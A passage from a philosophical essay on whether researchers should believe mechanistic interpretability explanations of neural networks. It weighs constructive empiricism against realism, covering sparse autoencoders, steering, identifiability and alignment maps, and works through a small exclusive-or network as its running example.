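If representing OR just means meeting these conditions, researchers can check it by reading and changing activations. The objection would then succeed, because anyone who believed all the readings would also have to believe that h1 − h2 represents OR. But researchers often mean more than this when they say they have found *the* mechanism. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a model with two equally simple explanations that a symmetry of the model swaps. No even-handed criterion favors one over the other, even with full access to the model. Anyone who says that only one of them is the real mechanism is claiming more than the readings show, and van Fraassen's agnostic can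 withhold belief in that claim.

### What van Fraassen's own test says

As a rough guide, van Fraassen calls something observable if we would observe it were it present to us in the right circumstances. He counts only perception without instruments as observation. Jupiter's moons are observable because someone close enough would see them, but cells are not, because a person looking through a microscope sees only an image. He compares the image to a rainbow, which everyone can see and photograph although there is no coloured arch in the sky.

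It is unclear whether activations count as observable under this test. If an activation is an electrical state in a computer chip, nobody can see it. The researcher sees a numeral on a screen, which is like the image in the microscope. Van Fraassen would then have to call activations unobservable, although researchers rarely doubt the numbers they read.

An activation could also be a number that anyone can calculate. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call networks mathematical objects, and a student can work out with a pencil that h1 is 2 when both inputs are on. Nobody can see a number either, and Rosen argues that constructive empiricists should regard abstract objects as unobservable. But the student is not guessing about something hidden, as a physicist might be with electrons. The test is whether we would see the thing if it were present to us, and a number cannot be present to anyone.

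Doing the sum by hand with a pencil also allows a check that microscopes do not. Van Fraassen trusts the reflection of a tree in a lake because he can compare it with the tree, but nobody can compare the image of a microbe with the microbe seen directly. The student can compare the number on the screen with her own calculation. If they match, she knows that the computer did the sum correctly, but not whether the result is a count.

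The test is even less help with representation, because van Fraassen designed it for things such as moons and electrons, whereas representation is a relation. Someone who sees a knot in a friend's handkerchief cannot see that it stands for a dentist's appointment, but this fact is not hidden as an electron is, because she can ask the friend who tied it. Researchers cannot find out what a trained network's activations stand for in this way, because nobody chose what they should stand for.

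The agnostic does not need to decide what activations are. The printed readings are public, and her theory has to fit them whatever produces them. Müller and colleagues' 2026 framework allows for this by letting researchers count measurements from inside a classifier as observations.

A researcher who withholds belief about a network's mechanism has a harder time explaining why anyone should take readings of its activations in the first place. Dellsén objects in *Expanding the Empirical Realm* that scientists want to extend what they can observe, but that doing so would be a needless risk if they aimed only at adequate theories. A theory that fits all of a classifier's answers might fail once someone looks at the classifier's activations. Van Fraassen replies that science can have further aims, such as more complete theories, and that instruments could often expose the same failures anyway.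 This reply is fair, but a researcher who opens up a network to get a more complete theory of it seems to share the realist's aim of finding out how the network works.

### Knowing every weight

Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that researchers can know a network's weights and arithmetic exactly and still not understand the network. This is a problem for the view that understanding is just believing enough truths.

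For any input, researchers can write out every step of a network's calculation, as with the exclusive-or network earlier. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this the *straightforward explanation* and note that it is a formal proof of the network's output for that input. It is true and leaves nothing out, but it usually isn't illuminating.

For the abalone network, the proof would contain about 3,400 multiplications. An auditor who checked every one would have an excellent justification for believing a complete and true account of why the network put this abalone in the second class. But she would have to start the calculation again to find out whether the network would put a heavier abalone in the same class, and she could not say which measurements mattered most or what any neuron contributes.

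Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe the auditor's problem with a distinction from the neuroscientist David Marr. She knows how the network carries out its calculation (the *implementation level*) but not what procedure the calculation follows (the *algorithmic level*). Linnemann and Michels complained that an accurate model of what depends on what can be too crude to give understanding. The auditor's account has the opposite fault, because it contains every detail and she cannot see any pattern in them. Dellsén's account implies that she lacks a grasp of the list of weights, since the list itself could hardly be more accurate or comprehensive.

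Belief in a complete and true account is therefore not sufficient for understanding, but it may still be necessary. Khalifa could say that the auditor also needs a true belief about the procedure the network follows, or that she needs the ability to answer what-if questions in addition to her beliefs. In both cases, belief would still be necessary.

To show that belief is unnecessary, Dellsén needs an example of someone who understands the network without believing the explanation. Suppose the auditor has a colleague who has checked the same 3,400 multiplications. The colleague also has an account of which neurons combine which measurements, and he uses it to answer what-if questions quickly. The account is correct. He accepts it in van Fraassen's sense, meaning he believes it fits everything observable about the network but takes no view on whether the network really works that way.

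The colleague seems to understand the network better than the auditor does. As with the engineer who doubted her circuit account, Khalifa would have to say that the colleague doesn't understand the network through this account until he believes it. But it is harder to say of the colleague than of the engineer that he knows too little about the network, since he knows every weight and has checked every step.

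An opponent could say that the colleague understands the network because he believes the account fits everything observable, a belief the auditor lacks. The opponent would then preserve a link between understanding and belief, but would also concede that the colleague can understand the network through an explanation he does not believe.

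## The case for believing mechanistic explanations of networks

The colleague who checked all 3,400 multiplications in the abalone network uses an account of its neurons that he does not believe. A realist would say he is being too cautious. If the account correctly describes what each neuron contributes, and keeps predicting what happens when he changes one, the obvious reason is that the network works roughly that way.

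Realists about mechanistic explanations hold that good ones describe structure the network really has, so researchers may believe them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi develop this view in detail.

### Explanations inside a network

Ayonrinde and Jaburi start from the fact that networks *generalise*, or perform well on inputs outside their training data. The training data contain regularities because the world does, and a network can use a regularity on new inputs only if training has left some trace of it in the weights. On their *Explanatory View*, these learned structures are the reason for the network's behaviour, and researchers can extract an explanation from them. The ideal version of this explanation is the *ur-explanation*. It may be uninteresting, since Ayonrinde and Jaburi grant that some networks memorise answers or rely on a collection of faulty rules of thumb.

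A network contains a mechanism, but there is no explanation until someone describes it. The realist needs only the mechanism to exist, because her description can then be right or wrong about it.

Their four conditions on a mechanistic explanation, which came up briefly at the start, are as follows:

- *Model-level.* It explains the network itself and not the larger system around it, which may include web search or a rule for choosing among likely words.
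- *Ontic.* It refers to real things. If someone says that the aether pushed a bottle, which pushed a pen off a desk, her explanation fails because there is no aether.
- *Causal-mechanistic.* It traces an unbroken chain of causes. "The cube is heavy because it consists of tungsten atoms" mentions only real things but leaves out the steps.
- *Falsifiable.* It makes predictions that could turn out to be wrong.

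These conditions are demanding. Haiku's attribution graph for the malware request in scrambled spelling does not meet them because it consisted largely of error terms, which leave gaps in its chain of causes.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi add in a footnote that non-realists may be unable to give ontic explanations, because they may not believe in the things an explanation mentions. This confuses whether an explanation is true with whether the person giving it believes it. If van Fraassen and a realist write down the same account of a circuit, either both accounts refer to real features or neither does. The ontic condition is therefore a reason to require truth, as Dellsén does, but not belief.

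An explanation is *explanatorily faithful* to the extent that it matches the ur-explanation. Researchers check this by using the explanation to predict the activations at each layer and comparing them with the network's actual activations. *Behavioural faithfulness* is weaker, because it requires only that the explanation give the same outputs as the network. A list of the four correct answers to exclusive-or is behaviourally faithful to the small network, but it has no intermediate values to compare.

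Explanatory faithfulness, defined this way, is still too easy to achieve. Accounts A and B both give the right values for h1 and h2 in every row, so both are perfectly faithful, although Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that there is only one ur-explanation. Anthropic's local replacement models also meet this definition because of their error terms. A realist therefore has to require that an explanation also predict activations that nobody used to construct it.

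Realism does not guarantee that anyone could understand the ur-explanation. A network might rely on *alien concepts*, which no human could grasp however well someone explained them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture that few such concepts matter, but say they have no argument for this yet.

### The no-miracles argument

Hilary Putnam argued that realism is the only philosophy that does not make the success of science a miracle. Satellite navigation works because engineers correct for the effects that relativity predicts, and it would be an astonishing coincidence if relativity were nowhere near the truth. Ayonrinde and Jaburi set out the argument roughly like this:

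1. Scientific theories are extraordinarily successful at predicting new phenomena.
2. If they were very far from the truth, this success would be miraculous.
3. A straightforward reason for the success is better than a miracle.
4. So our best theories are approximately true, and the things they posit, such as electrons, are real.

They use this argument twice. They first apply it by treating the network itself as the theory. Networks make accurate predictions about new data, which would be miraculous if nothing inside them corresponded to the regularities in the data. They conclude that trained networks contain real representations and that there is an ur-explanation to find.

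Van Fraassen replied to Putnam that science discards theories that fail, so the success of the surviving ones is no surprise. This almost literally describes how a network is trained, since training repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce errors. But van Fraassen's reply explains only why the network does well on its training data. Its success on new data needs another explanation, and the realist seems to be right that something in the network fits the regularities in the data. That conclusion is modest, because a network could fit them with thousands of separate shortcuts and no compact mechanism.

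In the second use of the argument, the theory is a researcher's explanation of the network. Suppose this explanation predicts the activations at every layer very successfully, and these activations meet Harding's conditions for representation when researchers intervene on them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi conclude that we then have reason to believe the explanation is close to the ur-explanation, because it would be miraculous if such explanations were routinely wrong.

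How strongly passing a test supports an explanation depends on the base rate, which is the share of the explanations tested that are correct. Suppose researchers put 1,000 explanations through a test that every correct explanation passes, along with one in ten incorrect ones. If 500 of the explanations are correct, then 500 correct and 50 incorrect ones pass, and an explanation that passes has a 91 per cent chance of being correct. If only 50 are correct, then 50 correct and 95 incorrect ones pass, and the chance falls to 34 per cent. Colin Howson accused defenders of the no-miracles argument of ignoring the base rate. Ayonrinde and Jaburi rely on a version by Richard Dawid and Stephan Hartmann that takes into account how often theories in a field succeed. Their argument therefore depends partly on the record of interpretability research.

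Ayonrinde and Jaburi's example of a faithful explanation is an account of how a small network does modular arithmetic, which is arithmetic on numbers that wrap around like the hours on a clock. They note that other explanations are less faithful layer by layer, and that the statistical tests researchers use in practice may be much too weak to establish faithfulness. So even if their argument is sound, it justifies belief in rather few existing explanations.

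### Whether simplicity is evidence of truth

More than one explanation may pass the tests. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, mention two research groups that gave inconsistent accounts of how the same model performs an algorithmic task. To choose between such accounts, they propose a list of *explanatory virtues*, which they define as properties that reliably indicate truth. Researchers may also value properties that are not virtues in this sense. The main virtues on the list are:

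| Virtue | Measure |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Probability of the data used to construct the explanation, if the explanation is true |
| Fruitfulness | Probability of data nobody had at the time, if the explanation is true |
| Co-explanation | How much better the explanation accounts for the data together than one item at a time |
| Simplicity | Number of things posited, length of description, or length of the shortest program that generates the explanation |
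| Being hard to vary | No small change improves the score "log of accuracy minus complexity" |
| Lawfulness | Whether the explanation appeals to general laws |

They consider simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary the most important criteria for choosing between explanations. Fruitfulness is the easiest to defend as evidence, since nobody can tailor an explanation to data they don't have. But van Fraassen could accept it as evidence of empirical adequacy rather than truth. He disagrees with realists more sharply about simplicity, which he considers a reason to use a theory but not to believe it.

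The three measures of simplicity can rank explanations differently. Accounts A and B of the exclusive-or network each posit two quantities, so they tie on the number of things posited. B's quantities take fewer values and so are quicker to write down, but B needs an extra line to say how OR is spread over two units. Which description is shorter overall depends on the language. Ayonrinde and Jaburi measure length relative to a background theory, so researchers with different background theories could rank the two accounts differently. It is hard to see why a fact about the network should depend on a researcher's vocabulary.

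Researchers usually judge the simplicity of a sparse autoencoder's explanations by how few features are active. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that judging them by description length instead prevents unwanted splitting of features and gives researchers a principled way to choose the dictionary's size. They acknowledge that the right measure for interpretability is still an open question. They mostly refer readers to the philosopher Samuel Schindler for the claim that the virtues indicate truth.

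Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober gave a better argument for simplicity in 1994. A theory with many adjustable parts can fit accidents in the data, so a simpler theory that fits the old data equally well will usually predict new data better. Simplicity is therefore evidence, but again only of accurate prediction, which van Fraassen can accept.

*Compact proofs* come closer to connecting simplicity with truth. A researcher can prove how often a small network answers correctly by running it on every possible input, but the proof is very long. With a good explanation she can take shortcuts, for example by showing that the network treats a group of inputs alike. A program then uses the weights and the explanation to calculate a guaranteed minimum accuracy. Ayonrinde and Jaburi report that faithful explanations lead to shorter proofs and stronger guarantees. A short proof with a strong guarantee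 is therefore evidence that the network has the structure that made the shortcuts possible. Nobody yet knows how to get useful guarantees this way for much larger models. For those models, simplicity makes an explanation easier to work with but is not much of a reason by itself to believe it.

### Hacking's argument from manipulation

The philosopher Ian Hacking thought that realists relied too much on explanation. In *Representing and Intervening* (1983), he argued that physicists' best reason to believe in electrons is that they use them as tools. He described an experiment in which physicists changed the charge on a small metal ball by spraying it with electrons or positrons, and concluded that anything people can spray is real. On his view, called *entity realism*, a physicist may believe in electrons while doubting every theory about them.

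*Steering*, in which researchers strengthen or weaken a feature while a model is running, is the closest thing in interpretability to spraying electrons. In 2024 Anthropic strengthened a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in one of its models, and the model brought up the bridge in conversations about almost anything. By Hacking's standard, this looks like a good reason to believe the feature is real.

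But steering can succeed too easily. If a researcher adds 0.3 to h1 and 0.1 to h2 in the exclusive-or network, the output always rises by 0.3 − 2 × 0.1 = 0.1. Nobody would conclude that this arbitrary mixture is one of the network's real parts. Steering also doesn't help her choose between Accounts A and B. If both inputs are off and she raises h1 to 1, the output becomes 1. Both accounts predict this, A because the count is now 1 and B because OR is now 1.

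Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) make a similar point in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* by distinguishing causal relevance from causal role. When neuroscientists suddenly silence a certain region of a zebra finch's brain, they disrupt the bird's singing at once, but if they destroy the region permanently, the bird recovers its song. The sudden silencing disrupts other regions, so it does not reveal what the silenced region does. Likewise, a researcher who pushes a feature far beyond its normal strength may learn that it affects the output without learning what it does in ordinary conversations.

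Hacking's stricter standard avoids some of these problems. He said that scientists commit themselves to a thing's existence when they use it to investigate something else, but not when they only experiment on it. Lindsey and colleagues came close to this when they swapped in California features to learn what Haiku does with a U.S. state once it has one. Their result is a better reason to believe that something in the model carries the state than to believe in the individual features, because any other directions that carried the same information should have worked equally well.

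### The strong feature hypothesis

Many interpretability researchers used to believe in the individual features too. Lewis Smith argued against this belief in *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024), written in a personal capacity while he worked on interpretability at Google DeepMind. Smith considers it well supported that networks represent some things as directions in activation space. A stronger claim is that they represent everything this way. The *strong feature hypothesis* adds that each direction has a single meaning a person can understand. If this hypothesis is true, a good enough sparse autoencoder should find the network's real parts.

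The many directions that researchers have found support the weak reading but reveal little about the rest of the network. There is also evidence against the strong reading. Joshua Engels and colleagues found that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which takes two dimensions. In a comment on Smith's post, a researcher who had tested steering on a large scale reported that many concepts did not steer well, and took this as a sign that models do not represent those concepts as directions.

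Smith's more philosophical arguments draw on Daniel Dennett, who described a chess program that seems to think it should get its queen out early, although no line of its code contains that rule. The tendency comes from the way the whole program works. A language model's goals could be *tacit* in the same way, and a researcher who looked for a feature representing such a goal would not find one. This possibility is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to find every important property of a model in a list of features.

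Smith also argues that the hypothesis leads to a regress. If a model understands a concept by activating a feature for it, something has to explain how the feature understands the concept. In a later review of his post, Smith called this objection probably fatal to any version on which each feature has a single meaning. That seems too strong, because a realist can answer that the feature understands nothing and gets its meaning from how later layers use it. Smith himself thinks that representations get their meaning from their function. The regress is a problem only for researchers who label a feature without explaining how later layers use it.

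*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask et al., 2025) gives more direct evidence against the idea that sparse autoencoders find a network's basic units. Leask and colleagues moved features from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. Some of these features improved the smaller dictionary's performance, so it had been incomplete. They also trained a sparse autoencoder on the features of another sparse autoencoder and found that many of those features were not atomic. They broke down into combinations of features from a smaller dictionary, as though a feature for Einstein turned out to be a mixture of features for scientists, fame and Germany. Leask and colleagues suggest that researchers could choose whatever dictionary size suits their task.

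In his review, Smith wrote that he should have been more confident and should have titled the post "the strong feature hypothesis is wrong". He said that "SAE realism" had once been extremely widespread but was now much less so, and that people still found sparse autoencoders (SAEs) useful for exploring and debugging models. This is one researcher's impression, not a survey. If he is right, many researchers now use features much as van Fraassen would have advised, without believing that the features are the network's real units.

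Ayonrinde and Jaburi's realism does not depend on the strong feature hypothesis, because they leave open how networks represent features. But the hypothesis's success still poses a difficulty for the no-miracles argument. Smith recalls that earlier work on toy models gave theoretical reasons to expect networks to store features as directions. This implied that something like a sparse autoencoder should find meaningful features. When researchers tried it, they found many, so a surprising prediction came true even though the strong hypothesis behind much of the excitement was probably false.

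The history of science contains many such cases. In 1981 the philosopher Larry Laudan listed theories that had been successful but later turned out to be false, including the theories that heat is a fluid called caloric and that light travels through an aether. The *pessimistic induction* concludes that today's successful theories are probably false too. A single hypothesis that lost support within a few years is too little evidence for an induction about interpretability, and losing support is not the same as being refuted. But its decline is a reason to choose a lower base rate in the earlier calculation, where the chance that an explanation was correct ranged from 91 to 34 per cent.

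### Believing only what persists

Some realists accept Laudan's examples but point out that parts of the old theories survived. In 1989 John Worrall gave the example of Augustin Fresnel's theory that light is vibrations in an aether. Physicists gave up the aether, but Fresnel's equations for reflected light reappeared in James Clerk Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism. Worrall concluded that physicists should believe in the structure the equations describe and not in the aether. Kyle Stanford objected that people can pick out the surviving parts only with hindsight, so Fresnel's contemporaries could not have known which parts of his theory to believe.

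Interpretability researchers can partly avoid this problem by building the same dictionary many times to see which parts come back. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 sparse autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, an older language model. Each had 16,384 features. All 96 used the same data in the same order and differed only in the random numbers they started from. For each feature in one dictionary, the researchers calculated

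reappearance rate = (number of other dictionaries with a matching feature) ÷ 95.

Two features counted as a match if the angle between their directions was at most about 45 degrees (a cosine similarity of at least 0.7). This threshold is stricter than it sounds, because in a space with hundreds of dimensions two random directions are nearly always close to perpendicular.

About 52 per cent of the features were stable, meaning that they reappeared in at least 95 per cent of the other dictionaries. About 10 per cent were unstable and reappeared in at most 5 per cent. Removing stable features damaged the reconstruction of the activations and GPT-2's next-token predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features tended to respond to superficial patterns, such as fragments of words.

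The unstable features still lay largely within a *subspace*, a flat region of a larger space, as a plane is in three dimensions. Gerasimov and colleagues found that one dictionary's subspace closely approximated those of the others, so the unstable features were not just noise. The same plane can have many pairs of axes. For example, Accounts A and B of the exclusive-or network describe the same plane of values for h1 and h2, but Account A uses the count and "both on" as its axes, while Account B uses OR and AND. A selective realist can believe in the plane without believing in either pair of axes.

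However, she should suspend judgement about unstable features rather than conclude that they are unreal. Gerasimov and colleagues also created artificial data from 100 features they had chosen, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The sparse autoencoders found the other 80 in nearly every run, but the features they found in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time and matched the originals poorly. All 100 features were equally real, so a feature can be real and still fail to reappear. Gerasimov and colleagues warn that they have not shown that every unstable feature in a real model arises this way.

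A feature can also reappear without being real. The 96 autoencoders all relied on the assumption that the network combines a few directions at a time, and a shared mistake could lead them all to the same wrong feature. The method does affect how many features reappear. With an older kind of sparse autoencoder, 81 per cent of features were stable, although it reconstructed the activations less accurately. But the method cannot fully explain the stability, since few features reappeared when the researchers used an untrained network. The researchers compared only dictionaries of the same size, so a stable feature might still break down into several others, as many features did for Leask and colleagues. Researchers can also mislabel a feature every time, even if it reappears in every dictionary.

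The selective realist also gives up some of the explanation. If she believes only that a certain subspace affects Haiku's answer, she cannot say why the answer was "Austin". Hu and colleagues suggest looking for stability at a higher level, and cite research in which a circuit's algorithm stayed fairly similar across training and model sizes while its components changed. She might therefore believe that Haiku finds the state first and then its capital. To explain how it does this, she still has to refer to particular Texas features, which she can accept without believing they are the network's own units.

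## Whether tests can single out one explanation

A researcher has good reason to believe an explanation only if her evidence counts against its rivals. In interpretability, that evidence comes mostly from interventions. If two explanations predict different results for the same intervention, carrying it out will refute at least one of them. The exclusive-or network has only two hidden units, so a reader can work out by hand whether interventions would decide between Accounts A and B.

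### Intervening on the exclusive-or network

When both inputs are on, h1 is 2, h2 is 1, and the output is 2 − 2 × 1 = 0.

According to Account A, h1 is a count and h2 signals that both inputs are on. To test this, a researcher switches off the signal by setting h2 to 0 and holds h1 at 2. Account A predicts an output of 2 − 2 × 0 = 2, and the network outputs 2.

According to Account B, h2 is AND and the difference h1 − h2 is OR. Her colleague tests this by switching off AND and holding OR at 1. He sets h2 to 0 and must also lower h1 from 2 to 1 to keep the difference at 1. Account B predicts an output of 1 − 0 = 1, which matches the network's output.

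Both accounts pass. Each researcher would say they turned h2 off and left everything else alone, but one got 2 and the other got 1 because they disagree about what counts as "everything else". Similarly, warming a gas by one degree takes more heat at constant pressure than at constant volume, and nobody treats the two measurements as support for rival theories of gases.

Further interventions would not help decide between the two accounts. Every intervention on the hidden units sets h1 and h2 to some pair of numbers, and both accounts then give an output of h1 − 2·h2. They differ only over states that the network never reaches by itself. With inputs of 0 and 1, the pair (h1, h2) is always (0, 0), (1, 0) or (2, 1). The test of Account A created the pair (2, 0), which in Account B's terms means that OR is 2. Since OR can only be 0 or 1, a defender of Account B must either stretch the meaning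 of OR or make no prediction.

It is unclear how much such artificial states matter. Méloux and colleagues describe a dispute in which Makelov and colleagues warned that an intervention can activate a dormant pathway and so misrepresent the mechanism. Wu and colleagues replied, among other things, that explanations found through such interventions still let people predict and manipulate the network.

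Accounts A and B are compatible if they describe only how the output depends on h1 and h2, because they then state the same fact in two coordinate systems. Méloux and colleagues mention a similar case in physics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics posit different underlying entities but give identical predictions. The accounts become rivals if each includes the claim that its own quantities are the ones the network really computes. No intervention tests that claim, so nobody has evidence for believing it of one account and not the other.

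The tests do rule out other accounts, such as the claim that the hidden units record whether x1 is on. The inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0) both produce h1 = 1 and h2 = 0, so the hidden units cannot record which input was on.

### Identifiability

Statisticians call a quantity *identifiable* if enough data of the right kind would leave only one possible value for it. Méloux and colleagues likewise call an explanation of a network's behaviour identifiable if it is the only one that meets a fixed standard. If Accounts A and B count as different explanations, intervening on the exclusive-or network's hidden units cannot single out one explanation of its behaviour.

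Identifiability depends on what people can do to the thing they are studying. Joshi and colleagues give the example of two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. Nobody can tell them apart by looking at them, picking them up or weighing them, even a thousand times, but someone with a magnet could do so at once.

Joshi and colleagues also stress that identifiability concerns what people can recover from the evidence, not what exists. One filing is magnetised even if nobody owns a magnet. A realist can therefore accept that current tests fail to single out an explanation and still hold that only one is true. This reply is fair in general but weaker for Accounts A and B. We know that a magnet would identify the magnetised filing, but we have already considered every possible intervention on the exclusive-or network's hidden units, and it is hard to say what other test could distinguish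 the two accounts.

### Every circuit in a small network

Researchers often write about finding "the circuit" for a task, as though there were only one. To find out whether the field's tests justify that assumption, Méloux and colleagues trained networks small enough to search exhaustively, or nearly so. One network computed exclusive-or with two hidden layers of three neurons each.

They searched this network in two ways. One search began with the network's parts, testing every circuit by deleting all the other neurons and connections. They found 85 circuits that still gave the right answers. They then tried to label each neuron in these circuits with a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that matched its activations. The circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent labellings each, which makes 45,543 explanations in total.

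The other search started with two algorithms that build exclusive-or out of simpler gates, and looked for neurons that could hold their intermediate results. The test replaced a candidate's activation with the value it had on a different input and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. Both algorithms passed perfectly, and there were 159 ways of placing them in the network.

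Despite these numbers, many of the explanations conflict less than they seem to. Méloux and colleagues found 59 working circuits and 114,230 labellings in another exclusive-or network, and they list all 24 labellings of one circuit. Half of them label a certain first-layer neuron as NAND (on unless both inputs are on), and the other half label it as NOR (on only when both inputs are off).

The labels NAND and NOR come from dividing the neuron's activation range at different points. Its activation is highest when no input is on, lower when one is on, and lowest when both are on. A threshold at −0.003 separates the last case from the others and gives NAND, while a threshold at 0.321 separates the first case and gives NOR. The researchers allowed each label only two values. With three, they could have said that the neuron carries a reversed count of the active inputs, and each label would then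 describe part of that count. The ambiguity between Accounts A and B is much the same.

Other labellings differ only over combinations of neuron states that never occur. In one, a second-layer neuron is on if the NAND neuron or the NOR neuron is on. In another, it copies the NAND neuron. Both give the same result on every input, because NOR is never on without NAND. They would give different results if someone forced NOR on and NAND off. The labelling test did not include this intervention, so a stricter test could perhaps distinguish them.

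The search that began with algorithms was more selective. Of 56 formulas for exclusive-or, only four fitted this second network, and the ordinary rules of logic reduce those four to two. One is "OR and not AND", and the other is the same formula with a redundant second check of OR.

All 85 circuits in the first network can be sufficient for exclusive-or, since each gives the right answers by itself. They conflict only if researchers claim that each is the one circuit the network uses. In the intact network all the parts run at once, and this test does not show that any one of the 85 is responsible for the network's answers.

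When Méloux and colleagues increased the width of the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations from the circuit search rose from 38 to 910,000. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one placement for an algorithm, and none had exactly one labelled circuit. Choosing the simplest or sparsest explanation still left more than one. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, as they had expected, because a network with more to do has less unused capacity. This reduction continued only up to four gates.

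Less is known about realistic networks. Méloux and colleagues trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers. They could not search the earlier layers, so the whole network may have at least that many valid circuits or none. They acknowledge that language models could differ from their small networks, but they think anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should show why.

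### Mapping any algorithm onto any network

Large networks seem to spread information over many neurons, so researchers who start from an algorithm can't check one neuron at a time. They use an *alignment map*, a reversible function that rewrites a layer's activations in new coordinates. Account A of the exclusive-or network needs no map because its quantities are h1 and h2, but Account B needs one that replaces h1 with h1 − h2 and keeps h2.

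Researchers assign some of the new coordinates to each intermediate result in the algorithm and test the match as follows:

1. They run the network on one input and record the coordinates for an intermediate result.
2. They run it on another input and replace those coordinates with the recorded ones.
3. They convert the coordinates back into activations and let the network finish.
4. They make the same replacement in the algorithm and compare the two outputs.

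*Interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of cases in which the outputs agree. Researchers train the map to raise this share, then measure it on new pairs of inputs.

These tests usually allow only linear maps, which add and subtract multiples of the activations. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that without this restriction, and under five assumptions, any algorithm for a task matches any network that performs the task.

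The two most important assumptions are that every layer gives different activations for different inputs, and that every layer has some activations that lead to each possible output. The map can then, in effect, identify the input from the activations, compute the algorithm's answer, and return activations that make the network give that answer. The remaining assumptions are that the possible inputs can be put in a numbered list, that the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order, and that the network performs the task.

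The small exclusive-or network violates the requirement that different inputs give different activations, because (0, 1) and (1, 0) produce the same activations in its hidden layer. No map, however complicated, could therefore make the proposal that the hidden units record x1 fit the network. Most language models meet the requirement, so proposals about them can't be ruled out this way. Sutter and colleagues show that, apart from rounding, transformers (the kind of network behind most language models) almost surely keep all inputs distinct when their weights are random.

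The theorem shows that a perfect map exists but not that anyone could find it from limited data, so Sutter and colleagues also trained maps. In one task, a small network receives two pairs of short lists of numbers and has to determine whether both pairs match or neither does. With linear maps, the comparisons within each pair were much harder to find in the third layer than in earlier ones, and a researcher might have concluded that the network was no longer using them. With complex maps, the network matched the explanation almost perfectly in every layer. Even a network with random weights reached a match of more than 80 per cent.

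The maps could not fit every algorithm. One that stores an unchanged copy of the first list stayed at about 50 per cent with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues think their maps were too small, because the network seems to retain this list.

They obtained more striking results with Pythia, a family of language models. The models had to complete sentences in which Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, where the correct continuation is "Juana". The algorithm they tested computes one intermediate result, the order in which the names appear. With a complex map, the algorithm matched models with random weights in 100 per cent of cases, even though those models cannot do the task.

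Here the explanation that passes is false. A model with random weights cannot work out who received the mango. It therefore has no mechanism for doing this, and the map must have supplied the ability. The theorem does not cover this case, because it applies only to networks that perform the task. Accounts A and B, by contrast, both correctly describe how their network behaves.

In a harder test, Sutter and colleagues trained the map on sentences with some names and tested it on sentences with others, and its accuracy was low. If the map had captured a genuine mechanism for finding the recipient, it should also have worked on names that were not in its training sentences.

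Restricting researchers to linear maps also helps, but only if networks store information linearly. In the largest Pythia model that Sutter and colleagues tested, linear maps matched the model increasingly well as it learned the task, while a complex map matched it almost perfectly from the start. They cannot formally justify concluding that the model stores the relevant information linearly, though they find that conclusion tempting. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so the maps may also have learned part of the task.

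The dilemma in their title is that researchers cannot use the test to find out whether networks are linear if they assume linearity, but the test is uninformative if they assume nothing. Testing the map on new names seems a better safeguard than assuming linearity, because it does not presuppose how the network stores information. It would not distinguish Account A from Account B, however, since both already work for every input the network can receive.

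### Plausible features in random networks

Sparse autoencoders have a related problem. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports that Heap and colleagues (2025) showed that these autoencoders can find features that look interpretable even in transformers with random weights. Joshi and colleagues cite the same work as evidence that automated interpretability scores can be high for random structure. Researchers compute these scores by having a language model describe each feature and measuring how well the description predicts which new texts activate it.

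The descriptions may well be true, even though the network has learned nothing. Different words enter a transformer as different lists of numbers, and random layers can preserve some of these differences. A feature in a random network could therefore respond reliably to certain words, and an accurate description of it could score highly. But a high score does not show that training created the feature or that the network uses it.

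The "dead salmon" of the title comes from a 2009 neuroscience study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain whose activity seemed to predict the emotional content of the photographs. The analysis covered so many places that some matched by chance, and the researchers had deliberately not corrected for this.

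*Dead Salmons* argues that interpretability makes the same error, which researchers can correct, but also has a deeper problem of identifiability, which better statistics alone will not solve. It proposes a general way of scoring explanations that would separate the two problems.

### Explanations as surrogate models

The proposal treats an explanation as a *surrogate model*, a simpler stand-in that answers questions about the network. To set up an interpretability task, researchers choose the questions and how much weight each has, the kinds of explanation they will admit, and a measure of how wrong an answer is. A question might be what the network would output if someone set a certain activation to 0. The score of an explanation is its expected error,

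expected error = sum over all questions of (weight of the question × error of the explanation's answer),

where the weights add up to 1. The task is identifiable if exactly one admissible explanation has the lowest expected error. Researchers may decide in advance to ignore certain differences, such as a rotation of the coordinates. If they declare that the change from h1 and h2 to h1 − h2 and h2 makes no difference, Accounts A and B count as one explanation and no longer threaten identifiability.

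The paper illustrates this with a model mentioned earlier, which has two interchangeable explanations. The model takes an input that is 0 or 1, copies it to two internal units, c1 and c2, and outputs 1 if either copy is 1. There are four possible circuits, containing neither copy, only c1, only c2, or both. A circuit predicts the output by setting every copy it leaves out to 0.

Suppose the input is 1 half the time. If the only question is what the model outputs, the circuit with c1 alone, the circuit with c2 alone and the circuit with both are all perfect. If we add four questions about what the model outputs when someone sets c1 to 0, c1 to 1, c2 to 0 or c2 to 1, and weight all five questions equally, the circuit with c1 alone makes errors on two of them. When c2 is set to 1, the model always outputs 1, but the circuit ignores the change and predicts 0 whenever the input is 0. When c1 is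 set to 0, the circuit always predicts 0, but the model still has c2 and outputs 1 whenever the input is 1. The circuit is wrong half the time on each of these two questions, so its expected error is (0.5 + 0.5) ÷ 5 = 0.2.

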